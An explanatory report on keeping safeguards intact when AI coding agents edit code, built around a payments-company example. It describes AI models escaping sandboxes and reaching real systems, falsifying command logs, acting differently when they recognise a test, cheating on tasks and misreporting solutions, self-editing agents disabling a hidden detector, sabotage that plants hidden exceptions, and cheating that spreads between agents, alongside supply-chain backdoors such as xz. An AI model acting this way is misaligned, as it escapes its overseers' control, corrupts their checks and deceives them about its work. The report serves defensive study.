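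Leaving the sandbox can be a step towards reward tampering, but a model might also do it for other reasons. Even a low rate of escapes would matter to a company that uses agents heavily. If a model left the sandbox in 1% of tasks, a company that ran 1,000 tasks would expect about ten escapes.

In August 2026, UK AISI reported on a test in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, as was then their normal practice, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates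 the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as low, up from very low, and explains that recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

Ozer and colleagues warned that newer models behave better when they recognise a test. If they do, it is hard to know how far Mythos 5.2's good test results carry over to normal work. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema (2026), who examines these data in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

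A small experiment suggests that telling a model its task is part of a benchmark can greatly reduce cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

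peralice did this work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and chose the prompt change that had looked most revealing in earlier tests. Across the whole of peralice's benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs, a third of the rate for Opus 5.5. But it didn't always admit to it. In some runs, the model described its solution as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, which made the solution sound more honest than it was. A company that relies on the agent's final report should have someone, or a separate program, compare the report with the code.

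### Accident, shortcut and sabotage

The 200 missed frauds could have disappeared from the test file for different reasons. The agent might have run a faulty tool for removing duplicates, which would make the deletion an accident. It might have deleted them to get a higher score, which would be a shortcut. Or it might have deleted them so that the company would install a fraud model that doesn't work, which would be sabotage. The test file and the 87.5% score are the same in all three cases.

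If the company computes the score from a protected copy of the file, deleting the file doesn't change the score, whatever the agent's reason for deleting it. Robust safety also doesn't depend on the agent's motive. Motive matters where the boundary has gaps and where the agent has to write the safeguard itself.

Accidents often begin when people tell the agent something false or when its environment has a fault. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. A network block that worked regardless of how anyone described the environment would have prevented the harm. A company can reduce accidents by checking that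 its instructions are true and by making destructive tools require confirmation.

An agent's mistaken beliefs about where it is don't settle the question of motive, because it might still take a step that it should have recognised as out of bounds. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found the same four, but no others as serious. This suggests that such incidents are rare, although the search relied partly on Claude to review the transcripts.

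Shortcuts seem to be the most common of the three. The models whose reasoning Thaman could read explicitly justified the cheat in 72% of their cheating runs, usually as a sensible way to save time.

Letting an agent stop and report a problem, and allowing enough time for the honest solution, should both help with an agent whose main goal is to finish its task. The company can also monitor the agent's reasoning, but the other 28% of Thaman's cheating runs contained no explanation for a monitor to find. Disabling a permission check can do just as much damage when the model only meant to save its user ten minutes.

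Sabotage is harder to defend against, because making the honest route easier won't deter an agent that is trying to make the safeguard fail. The agent's reports and its explanations in code comments may also be misleading. The evidence that agents sabotage safeguards comes mainly from experiments such as the one by MacDiarmid and colleagues, and current models may do so very rarely. But the consequences could be serious enough to justify some extra precautions when an agent works on a safeguard.

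At the payments company, a saboteur wouldn't need to tamper with the score. It could build a fraud model that catches 90% of the past frauds but ignores every transfer with a particular phrase in its reference line. The locked evaluation script would correctly report 90%. The past frauds don't contain the phrase, so no test based on them would reveal the gap, even if the company hid the test from the agent.

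The company could have people, or an agent from another developer, write the code that most directly decides which transfers to flag, and let the first agent work on the rest. It could also vary details of the hidden frauds that shouldn't matter, such as reference lines, names and times of day, and check whether the model's output changes. This would expose a hidden exception only if one of the changes triggered it, so someone would still need to read the code for conditions unrelated to fraud.

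## Agents that edit their own code and settings, and small changes that add up

So far, the payments company's agent has edited only the company's software, tests and data. Many agents can also edit their own tools, standing instructions, notes and permissions. A bad edit to any of these can affect every later task, and a series of edits can do serious damage even if each one looks harmless.

### The harness as a safeguard

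A harness is the software that runs a language model as an agent. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides it into eight parts, including the agent's tools, memory, standing instructions, sandbox and permissions. The paper lists the sandbox and permissions separately because either can fail while the other works. An agent in an intact sandbox can still delete files without asking, and an approval rule can't contain a program that has already escaped the sandbox.

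The harness also affects how safely a model behaves. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past isolation controls during internal security tests and broke into other organisations' systems. Gertler and colleagues report that OpenAI later ran preliminary experiments with its production harness and instructions instead of its research set-up. The models' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell more than 100-fold in some cases. The figure comes from OpenAI and from a single evaluation, so other harnesses may make much less difference.

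The payments company's lock is part of the harness too. The deny rule is a line in a settings file, and the sandbox works only if a setting turns it on. If the agent can edit those settings, it can remove the lock and then change the limit check. It might add an exception to the deny rule for an ordinary reason, such as a blocked edit holding up the Swiss franc task.

Gertler and colleagues compiled an example description of Claude Code from Anthropic's documentation, based on version 2.0 from September 2025. The parts that can change include the project's instruction file, tool configurations, permission rules and sandbox setting, all subject to the authority of the user or an administrator. Only an enforced policy or a file-system control prevents a part from being changed. A company using Claude Code therefore shouldn't assume that the permission rules are locked by default. It can put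 them in settings that only an administrator controls, outside the repository where the agent works, and recheck the documentation after each update.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Some researchers let agents rewrite themselves on purpose. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system started with one simple coding agent and repeated these steps:

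1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent studies the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The agent adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The system scores the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

Low-scoring agents stay in the archive, because a change that lowers the score at first may lead to a better one later. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent. The language model stayed the same throughout, so the gains came from changes to the harness, such as a more precise editing tool and a step that compared several attempts at a task.

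In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop its model from inventing tool results. When the model's input was very long, it sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text, including reports that tests had passed when it had never run them. The harness added markers to the log whenever the model used a tool. A detector searched the model's own text for those markers, which would show that the model was imitating a tool call. The researchers hid the detector from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

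One agent got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two rounds of changes in its line of descent. It had replaced the markers with a new log format, so the detector could no longer recognise an invented result. The next-best agent, which had partly solved the real problem, scored 1.67.

The detector stopped working because it relied on markers that the agent could edit, even though the detector's own code never changed and was hidden from the agent. The payments monitor would similarly stop raising alerts if someone renamed the label it looks for. A comment in the new code described the change as using a "structured format instead of text markers", which a reviewer could easily take for a clean-up. The researchers found this kind of cheating more often when the agents could see the detector, so hiding it helped but wasn't enough. In a stronger design, protected code would write the markers when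 each tool runs.

This was one case, with a model from 2024 and a score based on only three tasks, so it can't show how often self-editing agents disable detectors.

### What later systems keep fixed

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed procedure to turn test logs into proposed changes. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable too, so an agent could improve how it improves itself. In the main experiments, the agents still couldn't change how the system scored them or how it chose the next agent to modify. The researchers kept these parts fixed partly for safety but suggest making them editable in future work.

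Other projects protect different parts of the system. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) lets the search rewrite a complete harness, but a separate controller proposes, tests and records each change. The new harness runs without network access or credentials. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) protects the tools, the evaluator and the code that runs the agent, but allows updates to the contents of certain files, including the agent's permission lessons and guard policy. An update could therefore still weaken a safeguard whose code is locked.

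Ouroboros is a harness that rewrites its own core code while in public use. Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Ouroboros*, describe one agent, called Hope, that had run for 161 days by August 6, 2026. People can suggest changes to Hope, but the agent decides which ones to make. Several controls limit what it can do:

- A supervisor program reads the operator's stop command before the agent does and shuts down all the agent's processes.
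- The spending limit is outside the agent, whose ordinary tools can't raise it.
- AI reviewers assess each code change, and the system takes a digital fingerprint of the version they saw. Any later edit cancels the review, so the agent can't get approval for one version and save another.

The owner can also choose a mode that lets the agent edit its protected governance files, subject to review. Protecting the rules then depends on reviewers catching harmful edits. Hope's long run shows the design is practical, but it is weak evidence that the controls would stop an agent that was trying to get around them.

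*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) proposes that, at minimum, a harness should never control its own permissions, grader or audit logs. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) adds that creating a capability must not give an agent the authority to use it. At the payments company, for example, the agent could write a refund tool, but the tool would have no access to the bank until a person granted it.

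### What the operating system can protect

An agent needs to update some of its own files, especially its notes. These files are hard to protect because a harmful update and a useful one can look identical to the operating system, with the same program writing to the same file in the same way. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing defences work against these harmful updates. They assumed an attacker had already taken control of the agent through something it read, such as a web page.

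Marking the agent's memory file as read-only stopped the agent from writing to it directly, but the agent could still delete or replace the file because it controlled the folder. Three stronger Linux controls blocked all six kinds of change the researchers tried, but also blocked an update the operator had approved.

Detection involved a similar trade-off. A tool that looks for any change to important files caught 52 of 55 attacks but raised an alarm in 32 of 60 normal sessions. One of the most selective methods raised only three false alarms, but it could assess only 23 of the attacks and caught 15 of them.

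Backups worked well if the agent couldn't reach them. They restored the files after all eight attacks in one set of tests, but an attack that also targeted backups destroyed those kept under the agent's own account. Restoring a backup also discards any good updates made since, and someone has to know which copy was made before the damage.

Chen and colleagues conclude that changes to an agent's own files need a separate decision, for example by a trusted program that chooses which proposed updates to save. The payments company's agent never has to edit its own permissions or sandbox settings to do its job, so the company can block those edits completely with little downside. It could then reserve the slower approval process for notes and instructions.

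A poisoned benchmark can also lead a self-editing agent to write insecure code, as Roesner and Kohno (2026) show in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, which extends Ken Thompson's example of a compromised compiler. The effects often persist through later improvement on clean benchmarks.

### Fifty small losses

Gertler and colleagues use the term "progressive envelope degradation" for a series of changes that gradually weaken the limits around an agent. In their example, an agent edits a test to accept incomplete output, gives a new tool permission to write files, and then turns off the tool's approval requirement. A reviewer who sees these changes weeks apart might accept each one, even though together they give the agent more power and weaken the checks on it.

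Small edits can also add up to lower a monitor's detection rate. Suppose the company's monitor initially catches every test transfer that should raise an alarm, and each edit to the surrounding code makes it miss 1% of those it would still have caught. After *n* edits, it catches 0.99^*n* of them.

| Edits | Share caught | Loss against previous version | Loss against first version |
|---|---|---|---|
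| 1 | 99.00% | 1% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 98.01% | 1% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 97.03% | 1% | 2.97% |
| 10 | 90.44% | 1% | 9.56% |
| 50 | 60.50% | 1% | 39.50% |

If the company compares each version with the previous one and tolerates a 2% loss, its test will never fail, even though the monitor could end up missing two in five of the transfers. With the same tolerance but a fixed baseline, the test fails at the third edit.

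The company can lose this protection by resetting the baseline too often. If it reset the baseline after every two edits, the test would measure a 1.99% loss each time and again never fail. A person should therefore have to approve each new baseline and see the total loss since the first baseline.

The set of test transfers also has to be large enough. If the company drew a fresh sample of 100 each time, a monitor that really catches 97% would usually catch 94 to 100, so chance could hide or exaggerate a 3% loss. Reusing one large set makes comparisons more reliable, provided the agent can't see it.

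The effects of real edits vary, although the calculation assumes a 1% loss from each. Many edits will have no effect on the monitor, some will improve it, and one bad edit could disable it. The calculation shows only that a small average loss per edit adds up to a large one if nobody keeps track of the total.

### Gradual and sudden decline

Agents that improve themselves can become much less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues tested agents that changed their models, memory, tools or workflows. One coding agent worked through a set of software problems three times and saved general strategies from its attempts. Its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4% without these strategies to 54.4% with them, although the model was the same.

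Another system searched for a better workflow for solving programming problems. After 20 rounds, its refusal rate had fallen from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow produced three answers and combined them into a final one. This looked harmless, but the combining step tended to favour detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request could be the most dangerous.

Safety declined at different rates. Models that trained on their own data became less safe gradually over 200 steps. A simulated customer-service agent stayed stable for 50 rounds of conversation, then got much worse by round 60. Between those rounds, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with good ratings. A company that tests its agent only once a month could miss such a change for weeks. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends checking safety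 whenever an agent's state changes and again when the agent reuses what it saved.

Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original level. The models are now old, and refusing harmful requests is different from keeping a payment check intact. But the results fit Liang and colleagues' finding that agents with notes from earlier repairs were much more likely to hide a fault in a locked safeguard.

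### When one safeguard hides the loss of another

Even a fixed baseline can miss the loss of a backup safeguard. Suppose the company and its bank both refuse large payments without approval. If an edit disables the company's check, a test that counts unapproved payments will still find none because the bank stops them, even though the company has lost one of its two defences.

*Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) studied this problem in agents that rewrite their own instructions. In one set of tasks, an assistant's notes sometimes contained another person's login details. Four written rules told the assistant not to use them, and for the main model tested, two of the rules were each enough on their own to prevent it. In most experiments, the researchers proposed deleting one rule at a time. An automatic gate then compared the new instructions with the old and selected which to keep.

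One gate kept any version that solved more tasks. It accepted 63% of the deletions that another rule concealed, and five of its six runs ended with the assistant no longer adequately protected. Another gate, which required a statistically significant improvement, accepted only 2 of 42 such deletions, and the assistant stayed protected in all of its runs.

The stricter gate failed when the rules made the agent slower or less successful, because deleting a rule then really did improve performance. Larger tests made this worse, because they rewarded only finished work and were better at detecting the benefit of deleting a rule. In one comparison, where a rule reduced task success by about 15 percentage points, all six agents kept their protection when the gate used 20 tasks, but all six lost it when the gate used 40.

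The effect of the missing protection depended on the model. After one set of instructions lost three rules, the assistant still behaved well, misusing login details in 2.5% of runs. When So and colleagues gave the same instructions to a weaker model, the rate was 57.5%. Two stronger models stayed at or below 5%. A company that moves routine work to a cheaper model should therefore retest its safeguards with that model.

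These experiments can't show how often agents delete rules by themselves, because the researchers proposed most of the deletions. When a model rewrote the instructions freely, it rarely removed a whole rule but often loosened the checks within one.

Two defences preserved the backup rules. The first locked the safety instructions so that no edit could change them. The second tested each new version repeatedly, with a different safeguard switched off each time. For example, the payments company could switch off the bank's refusal in a test environment and confirm that its own check still blocks the payment.

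### Keeping a record of changes

A company needs to know what the harness looked like at the start to notice gradual changes. Gertler and colleagues recommend saving its configuration when each run begins and ends, and recording every important change in between. The record would include the old and new values, who or what requested the change, and who authorised it. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the record. In their example description, Claude Code has no dedicated record of this kind, though its logs allow a partial reconstruction.

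Protected storage can still hold entries that were false when written. Outside researchers investigating OpenAI's July incident found that agents had shared ways to make the recorded commands differ from the ones that ran. About 7% of the transcripts they assessed contained false entries, all small in scale. The company should therefore use protected code to record each change where it takes effect, and regularly compare the record with the settings in force.

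### Cheating that spreads between agents

A company may have many agents working in the same repository, where each can read and build on the others' code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether sharing code in this way spreads cheating. Its 17 experiments used ImpossibleBench problems, each with one faulty test. Most of the 20,111 agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

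Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a file of their teammates' earlier solutions, each marked as accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Although their instructions still prohibited cheating, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did less to prevent later cheating than one might expect. When an AI reviewer assessed the solutions, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the file still cheated. This may be partly because a rejected solution still shows how to pass the faulty test.

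Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each saw the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network was set up to cheat. Among the others, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

Whether an agent copies an accepted cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5, so a company shouldn't assume that one developer's models are always safer.

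Warnings worked best when they came early. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test before the system had labelled the cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came after the system had accepted the cheat. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.

At the payments company, merged code is equivalent to an accepted solution. If one agent's special case for a test is merged, other agents may treat it as approved and copy it. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The company should also remove any cheat it finds from the code and from the agents' shared notes, although Vaid didn't test whether this stops other agents from copying it.

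## What software supply-chain security protects and what it does not

The company's servers run a package that other programs build from the repository, and each build step can change the limit check without touching its source file. Removing a bad edit from the repository therefore helps only if the package matches the code in the repository.

### From source to running program

When someone merges a pull request, a build service (computers that assemble software automatically) downloads the dependencies, the outside packages the program uses, such as a library for encrypting connections. It then runs the build script, a set of instructions for compiling code, copying files and setting options. A release step sends the finished package to the company's servers.

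A new version of a dependency can change what a function returns. A build script might copy a permissive test version of the check over the real file, perhaps because an agent added the copy step while testing large payments and did not remove it. Someone with the right password could also release a package built from different source. An attacker with leaked credentials replaced a package this way at Codecov, which makes a test coverage tool.

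The build service can also remove a safeguard. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of industry guidelines now in version 1.2, gives an example in which the service keeps a cache of compiled files to avoid compiling the same source twice. A program calls a function named `CheckAuth` to decide whether a user has permission. An attacker compiles the file with an option that replaces this call with `true`. If the cache identifies compiled files only by their source, the next ordinary build uses the attacker's version, and the resulting program skips the permission check even though the check is still in the source.

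The remedy is to identify each cached file by everything used to build it, including the compiler and its options, and to control who can write to the cache. The payments company therefore has to include the build service, its cache and the build script in its trusted computing base.

### Thompson's compiler

In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson explained why reading source code can't rule out such changes. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a computer can run. Thompson described one that recognised the source of Unix's login command and compiled it into a program that always accepted a secret password. Anyone who read the login command's source would find nothing wrong.

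A careful reader might have found the addition in the compiler's own source, so Thompson added a second one, which made the compiler recognise its own source and put both additions back whenever it compiled a new version of itself. Thompson could then delete both from the source. Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes his conclusion that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code.

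According to thaliaarchi's *Trusting Trust*, Thompson tried this on colleagues. Someone noticed that the compiled compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, which a source review would not have shown. They rebuilt it from assembly code, which happened to remove the backdoor.

### The xz backdoor

Forty years later, an attacker used the build process against another login program, sshd, which lets people log in to a computer remotely. On some Linux systems, sshd loads liblzma, a library from the xz compression tools, which are found on most Linux systems. The attacker put a backdoor in liblzma without ever editing sshd.

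The account behind the attack belonged to a new maintainer, who had authority to change and release the software. According to the timeline on Vulners, a security database, two new "test files" containing stages of a malicious script appeared in the repository in February 2024. A compression tool needs sample compressed files for its tests, so the additions looked ordinary, and a reviewer can't read compressed data by eye.

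The release archives of xz versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a line in a build script that was missing from the repository, according to the explanation on Openwall (2024), which hosts the mailing list where the discovery became public. When someone prepared to compile xz, the line started a hidden script that used data from the test files and changed the instructions for compiling liblzma. The extra line was easy to miss because many C projects add generated build files to their archives, so people expect an archive to differ from the repository.

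Another of the attacker's changes is even closer to the payments company's problem. Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a program restrict its own access to files. xz's build file tests whether Landlock is available, and the attacker sabotaged that test on February 26. When the test fails, the build leaves out the protection, even though its source code is still there. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* recounts that Lasse Collin, the other maintainer, repaired the test on March 30 in a commit titled "Fix sabotaged Landlock sandbox check".

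By then the backdoor was public. CIRCL, a computer security response centre in Luxembourg, reports that Andres Freund found it on March 29 while investigating a performance problem in sshd. The backdoor had already caused errors in Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, and the attacker had released a supposed fix. Both clues came from how the software behaved, and the discovery depended to an uncomfortable degree on one engineer's curiosity about a slow login.

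A team that built xz from the repository and compared the result with the released version could have found a difference. But the attacker could also change the repository, and might have added the missing line to it if anyone had been making that comparison.

### A release workflow that nobody edited

TanStack publishes open-source libraries for web applications through npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes. Debian's *CVE-2026-45321* notes that the attackers did not modify the project's release workflow, the automated job that builds and publishes its packages.

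SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains how the attackers published the TanStack packages. One TanStack workflow ran code from strangers' pull requests with the project's own privileges. The attackers used it to put altered files in a cache, and the separate release workflow later loaded them. The altered code then took a temporary credential from the build machine's memory and published the packages directly.

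The malicious packages had valid provenance, a checkable record of where software came from and how it was built. The record correctly listed TanStack's repository, the release workflow and the build service, so a customer who checked all three would have accepted the packages.

The release workflow's tests caught a problem and both runs failed, but the attackers had already published their packages. According to SLSA, an alert for any package published by a failed run would have exposed the attack within minutes. TanStack later removed the setting that gave strangers' code the project's privileges.

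Attackers have kept using this approach. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another compromised npm package with valid provenance in September. *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (Poireault, 2026) describes a malicious workflow discovered in November. Both came after the changes announced in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) to make such attacks harder.

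### What each defence proves

Pinning a dependency fixes the exact version a build uses. If a team pins every dependency, each build uses the same versions unless someone edits the list of pinned versions. Pinning doesn't show that those versions are safe.

The team also has to pin a component's content, not just a version label. In March 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025) that a popular build component, which lists the files changed in a pull request, had been compromised and could reveal access keys and other secrets. Tenable's *CVE-2025-30066* records that the attacker had pointed existing version labels, from v1 to v45.0.7, at a malicious commit. Teams that had pinned a label therefore received the malicious code. Pinning a digest, which is a fingerprint computed from the content, would have kept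 them on the version they had chosen.

A build is reproducible if repeating it with the same inputs gives a bit-for-bit identical result. SLSA distinguishes this from a verified reproducible build, in which at least two independent build services confirm the result. Their agreement is good evidence that neither service altered the program. It doesn't protect against bad source code or a bad dependency, because both services will build the same bad program. Two services with the same flaw can also be compromised by the same attack.

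SLSA grades provenance by how hard it is to forge:

| Build level | What the build service does | What the provenance is good for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Produces provenance, which may be unsigned | Catching mistakes, such as a build from the wrong commit; anyone can forge it easily |
| 2 | Runs on a hosted platform that signs the provenance | Detecting changes made after the build |
| 3 | Also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from build steps | Strong protection against tampering during the build |

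Some news reports said the malicious TanStack packages had Level 3 provenance. The SLSA project disputes this, because npm's provenance reaches only Level 2 and a Level 3 service would have stopped one build from poisoning another's cache. An SLSA level also applies to only one build, so a Level 3 package can contain a dependency with no provenance, and a company has to check its dependencies separately.

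in-toto, an open framework, covers the whole chain of steps. A project lists the steps and who may carry out each one, and whoever performs a step signs a record of the files that went in and came out. A verifier can then check that the tested files are the ones that someone packaged, with no unexplained change in between. SLSA recommends in-toto's format for its own provenance. The signatures show that the right parties did the steps in the right order, but a signed test record is only as good as the tests.

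Rules about who must approve a change apply earlier, to the source code. SLSA describes an optional control, similar to GitHub's code owners, that requires approval from the named experts for each part of the repository a change touches. This proves that someone responsible for the changed files agreed to the change, but the payments team is still not asked to review the serializer edit.

Two-person review defines Level 4, the highest of SLSA's source levels. SLSA's *Source* requires at least two trusted persons to agree to every change before it enters a protected branch, and their approval must cover the final version. This makes it harder for one person to slip in a harmful change, but it doesn't prove that either person understood the change. SLSA's list of threats it does not address includes reviewers who approve changes without reading them and changes that trick reviewers.

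### An agent that already has permission

Suppose the payments company adopts all of these defences, and its agent then changes the serializer to send euros instead of cents. The dependencies are unchanged, and two independent build services produce identical packages. The Level 3 provenance correctly identifies the company's repository and build script, and the in-toto records show every step in order. If two reviewers approve what looks like a formatting change, it passes every supply-chain check, and a 25,000-euro transfer goes out without approval.

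Provenance records what happened during a build, but someone still has to decide whether the result is acceptable. TanStack's customers faced this problem because of an attack, but the company can face it without one. Outsiders had to combine three weaknesses to publish a TanStack package, and fixing any one of them would have stopped that particular attack. The coding agent doesn't need to exploit a weakness, because the company has given it permission to edit the serializer.

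A June 2026 attack on Red Hat falls between what supply-chain security protects and what it does not. According to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, an attacker took over an employee's GitHub account and pushed malicious commits without code review. Red Hat's own workflows then built at least 32 packages with accurate provenance. Because the attacker had the employee's access, the build system could not distinguish the malicious commits from the employee's work. Mandatory review might have stopped the commits.

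SLSA counts insiders as a threat, including an authorised person who makes an unauthorised change. A coding agent is more like such an insider than an outside attacker, but the fit is still poor. The company asked for a change to the serializer, so the edit is authorised by any standard that a signature or access rule can enforce, and its only fault is that it weakens the check.

In other ways, the company has an easier job than a victim of the xz attack. It decides what the agent may edit, it can see each edit before merging it, and an agent that makes an honest mistake won't try to hide it. These advantages help most if the company uses its review time to check what edits do, since it already knows where they came from.

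Supply-chain defences are also more useful when the agent's permissions are narrow. If the agent can edit the build script, the provenance will correctly show that the company used its official script, even though that script now contains the agent's change. The same problem arises if the agent can edit the dependency list. It might also add a malicious package whose name resembles a popular one, which SLSA doesn't currently address. The company should require an owner's approval for edits to the build script, the workflows and the dependency list, as it does for edits to the check.

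### Who counts as the second person

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. A pull request meets the two-person rule if one trusted person uploads it and another reviews it, or if two trusted persons review it. A coding agent that uploads its work from its own account isn't a trusted person, so two trusted persons must review the pull request.

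Common settings can fall short of this. *REQUIREMENTS MAPPING*, which describes a tool for checking SLSA's source levels, says the tool looks for at least one approval, among other settings. One approval is enough when a person wrote the change, but if an agent wrote and uploaded it, the same settings could let it through after only one person had looked at it.

A developer might instead submit the agent's work under their own name. The rule then requires only one more reviewer, which is reasonable if the developer has read the code. If they haven't, only one person has read it, though the record again suggests that two have. A developer who directs an agent must also not be able to use it as the reviewer. SLSA warns that a person who controls both their own account and a robot account with review rights can approve their own changes.

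Exceptions to two-person review need the same care. SLSA lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot", such as a tool that updates dependencies, but only if the robot works in explicitly defined contexts and no one person can influence its identity or code. A general coding agent hardly qualifies, since anyone who writes its task can steer what it does.

SLSA also describes a company that exempts documentation files from review, which lets an attacker submit a harmful program named `help.md`. This exception is even riskier with agents, because many read their standing instructions from Markdown files.

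### Signing what the agent did

The same approach can protect the records that determine an agent's reward. Ghosh (2026), in *Signed RL Environments*, builds training tasks in which an agent can act only through recorded paths. A separate program, which the agent can't reach, signs each command and network request before it takes effect, and signs a record whenever the agent opens a forbidden file. A verifier with no network connection then computes the reward from these records and the final state of the task's services. It ignores the agent's own account of its work, except for the required claims in the agent's report, which it checks against the evidence.

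In one task, an access key had leaked, and the agent had to replace it everywhere without opening a file that held other services' secrets. Three Claude models opened the file in 11 of 24 attempts: Haiku 5.5 in seven of eight, Sonnet 5.5 in three and Opus 5.5 in one. Typically the agent searched the whole project for remaining copies of the old key, and the search opened every file. Some agents filtered the secrets file out of the results, but the search had already read it. A grader that checked only the final state would have missed all 11 cases.

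Adding a paragraph that restated the limit and explained that a search counts as opening a file reduced the number to 0 of 24. The samples are small, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the reminder from that of the explanation. It still shows why it's useful to record what commands do, because the search commands didn't name the forbidden file and looked like careful work.

Ghosh also tests each grader before using it. Honest solutions must score 1 and scripted cheats must score 0. The released tasks come with 40 of these cheats, including faked test runs and secrets sent out in coded form. One cheat, which wrote the new key backwards into a startup file, scored 1 until Ghosh corrected the grader, which had not checked for a reversed key. Detecting changes to the records would not have exposed this cheat, because the records were accurate.

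The payments company would face the same difficulty. A signed record of the agent's work could show when it rewrote the serializer and which tests it ran afterwards. To find out whether the edit was harmful, the company would still have to send a large transfer through the finished program and see if the check blocked it.

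## Where to draw the protection boundary

The payments company locked the file that contains the limit because it was the obvious file to lock. It could choose better by starting from the payment and working backwards:

1. State the property to keep.
2. Find the point where the system can enforce it.
3. Trace backwards to everything that can affect that point.
4. Protect each item found, or change the system so that the item can no longer affect that point.

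### The property and the point of enforcement

The company's property P is that no payment order above 10,000 euros reaches the bank unless a human has approved that transfer. The rest of the procedure protects only what P covers. For example, the service could split a 25,000-euro transfer into three smaller orders without violating P. To prevent that, the company would have to limit the total sent to one recipient in a day, and the protected part would need its own record of earlier payments.

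The comparison with 1,000,000 only produces a result, which other code can ignore. The last place where the company can stop a payment is where its software uses the bank key to send the order, so the check should run there, on the same order that is sent.

### Tracing backwards through the program

Programmers can do much of the tracing with program slicing. In *Program Slicing*, Weiser (1981) described it as a method that experienced programmers already used when debugging. They start from a wrong result and ignore any code that couldn't have affected it. To make a slice, a programmer chooses a statement and the variables to watch there, then deletes the statements that don't affect those variables. Whenever the original program finishes, the slice must give those variables the same values at the chosen statement.

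Here is a simplified version of the payment code:

```
1  amount = read_amount(form)
2  language = read_language(form)
3  approved = has_approval(form.id)
4  if amount > LIMIT and not approved:
5      order = None
6  else:
7      order = amount
8  show_receipt(language)
9  send_to_bank(order)
```

The company wants to know what can affect `order` on line 9. Lines 5 and 7 set it, so both belong in the slice. Line 7 copies `amount`, so line 1 belongs too. Line 4 determines whether line 5 or line 7 runs, so it belongs even though it sets no variable, as does line 3, which supplies `approved`. Lines 2 and 8 don't belong because they affect only the receipt.

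The trace then continues into functions such as `has_approval`. In *Interprocedural Slicing Using Dependence Graphs*, Horwitz, Reps and Binkley extended slicing across function calls with a graph that covers all of a program's procedures.

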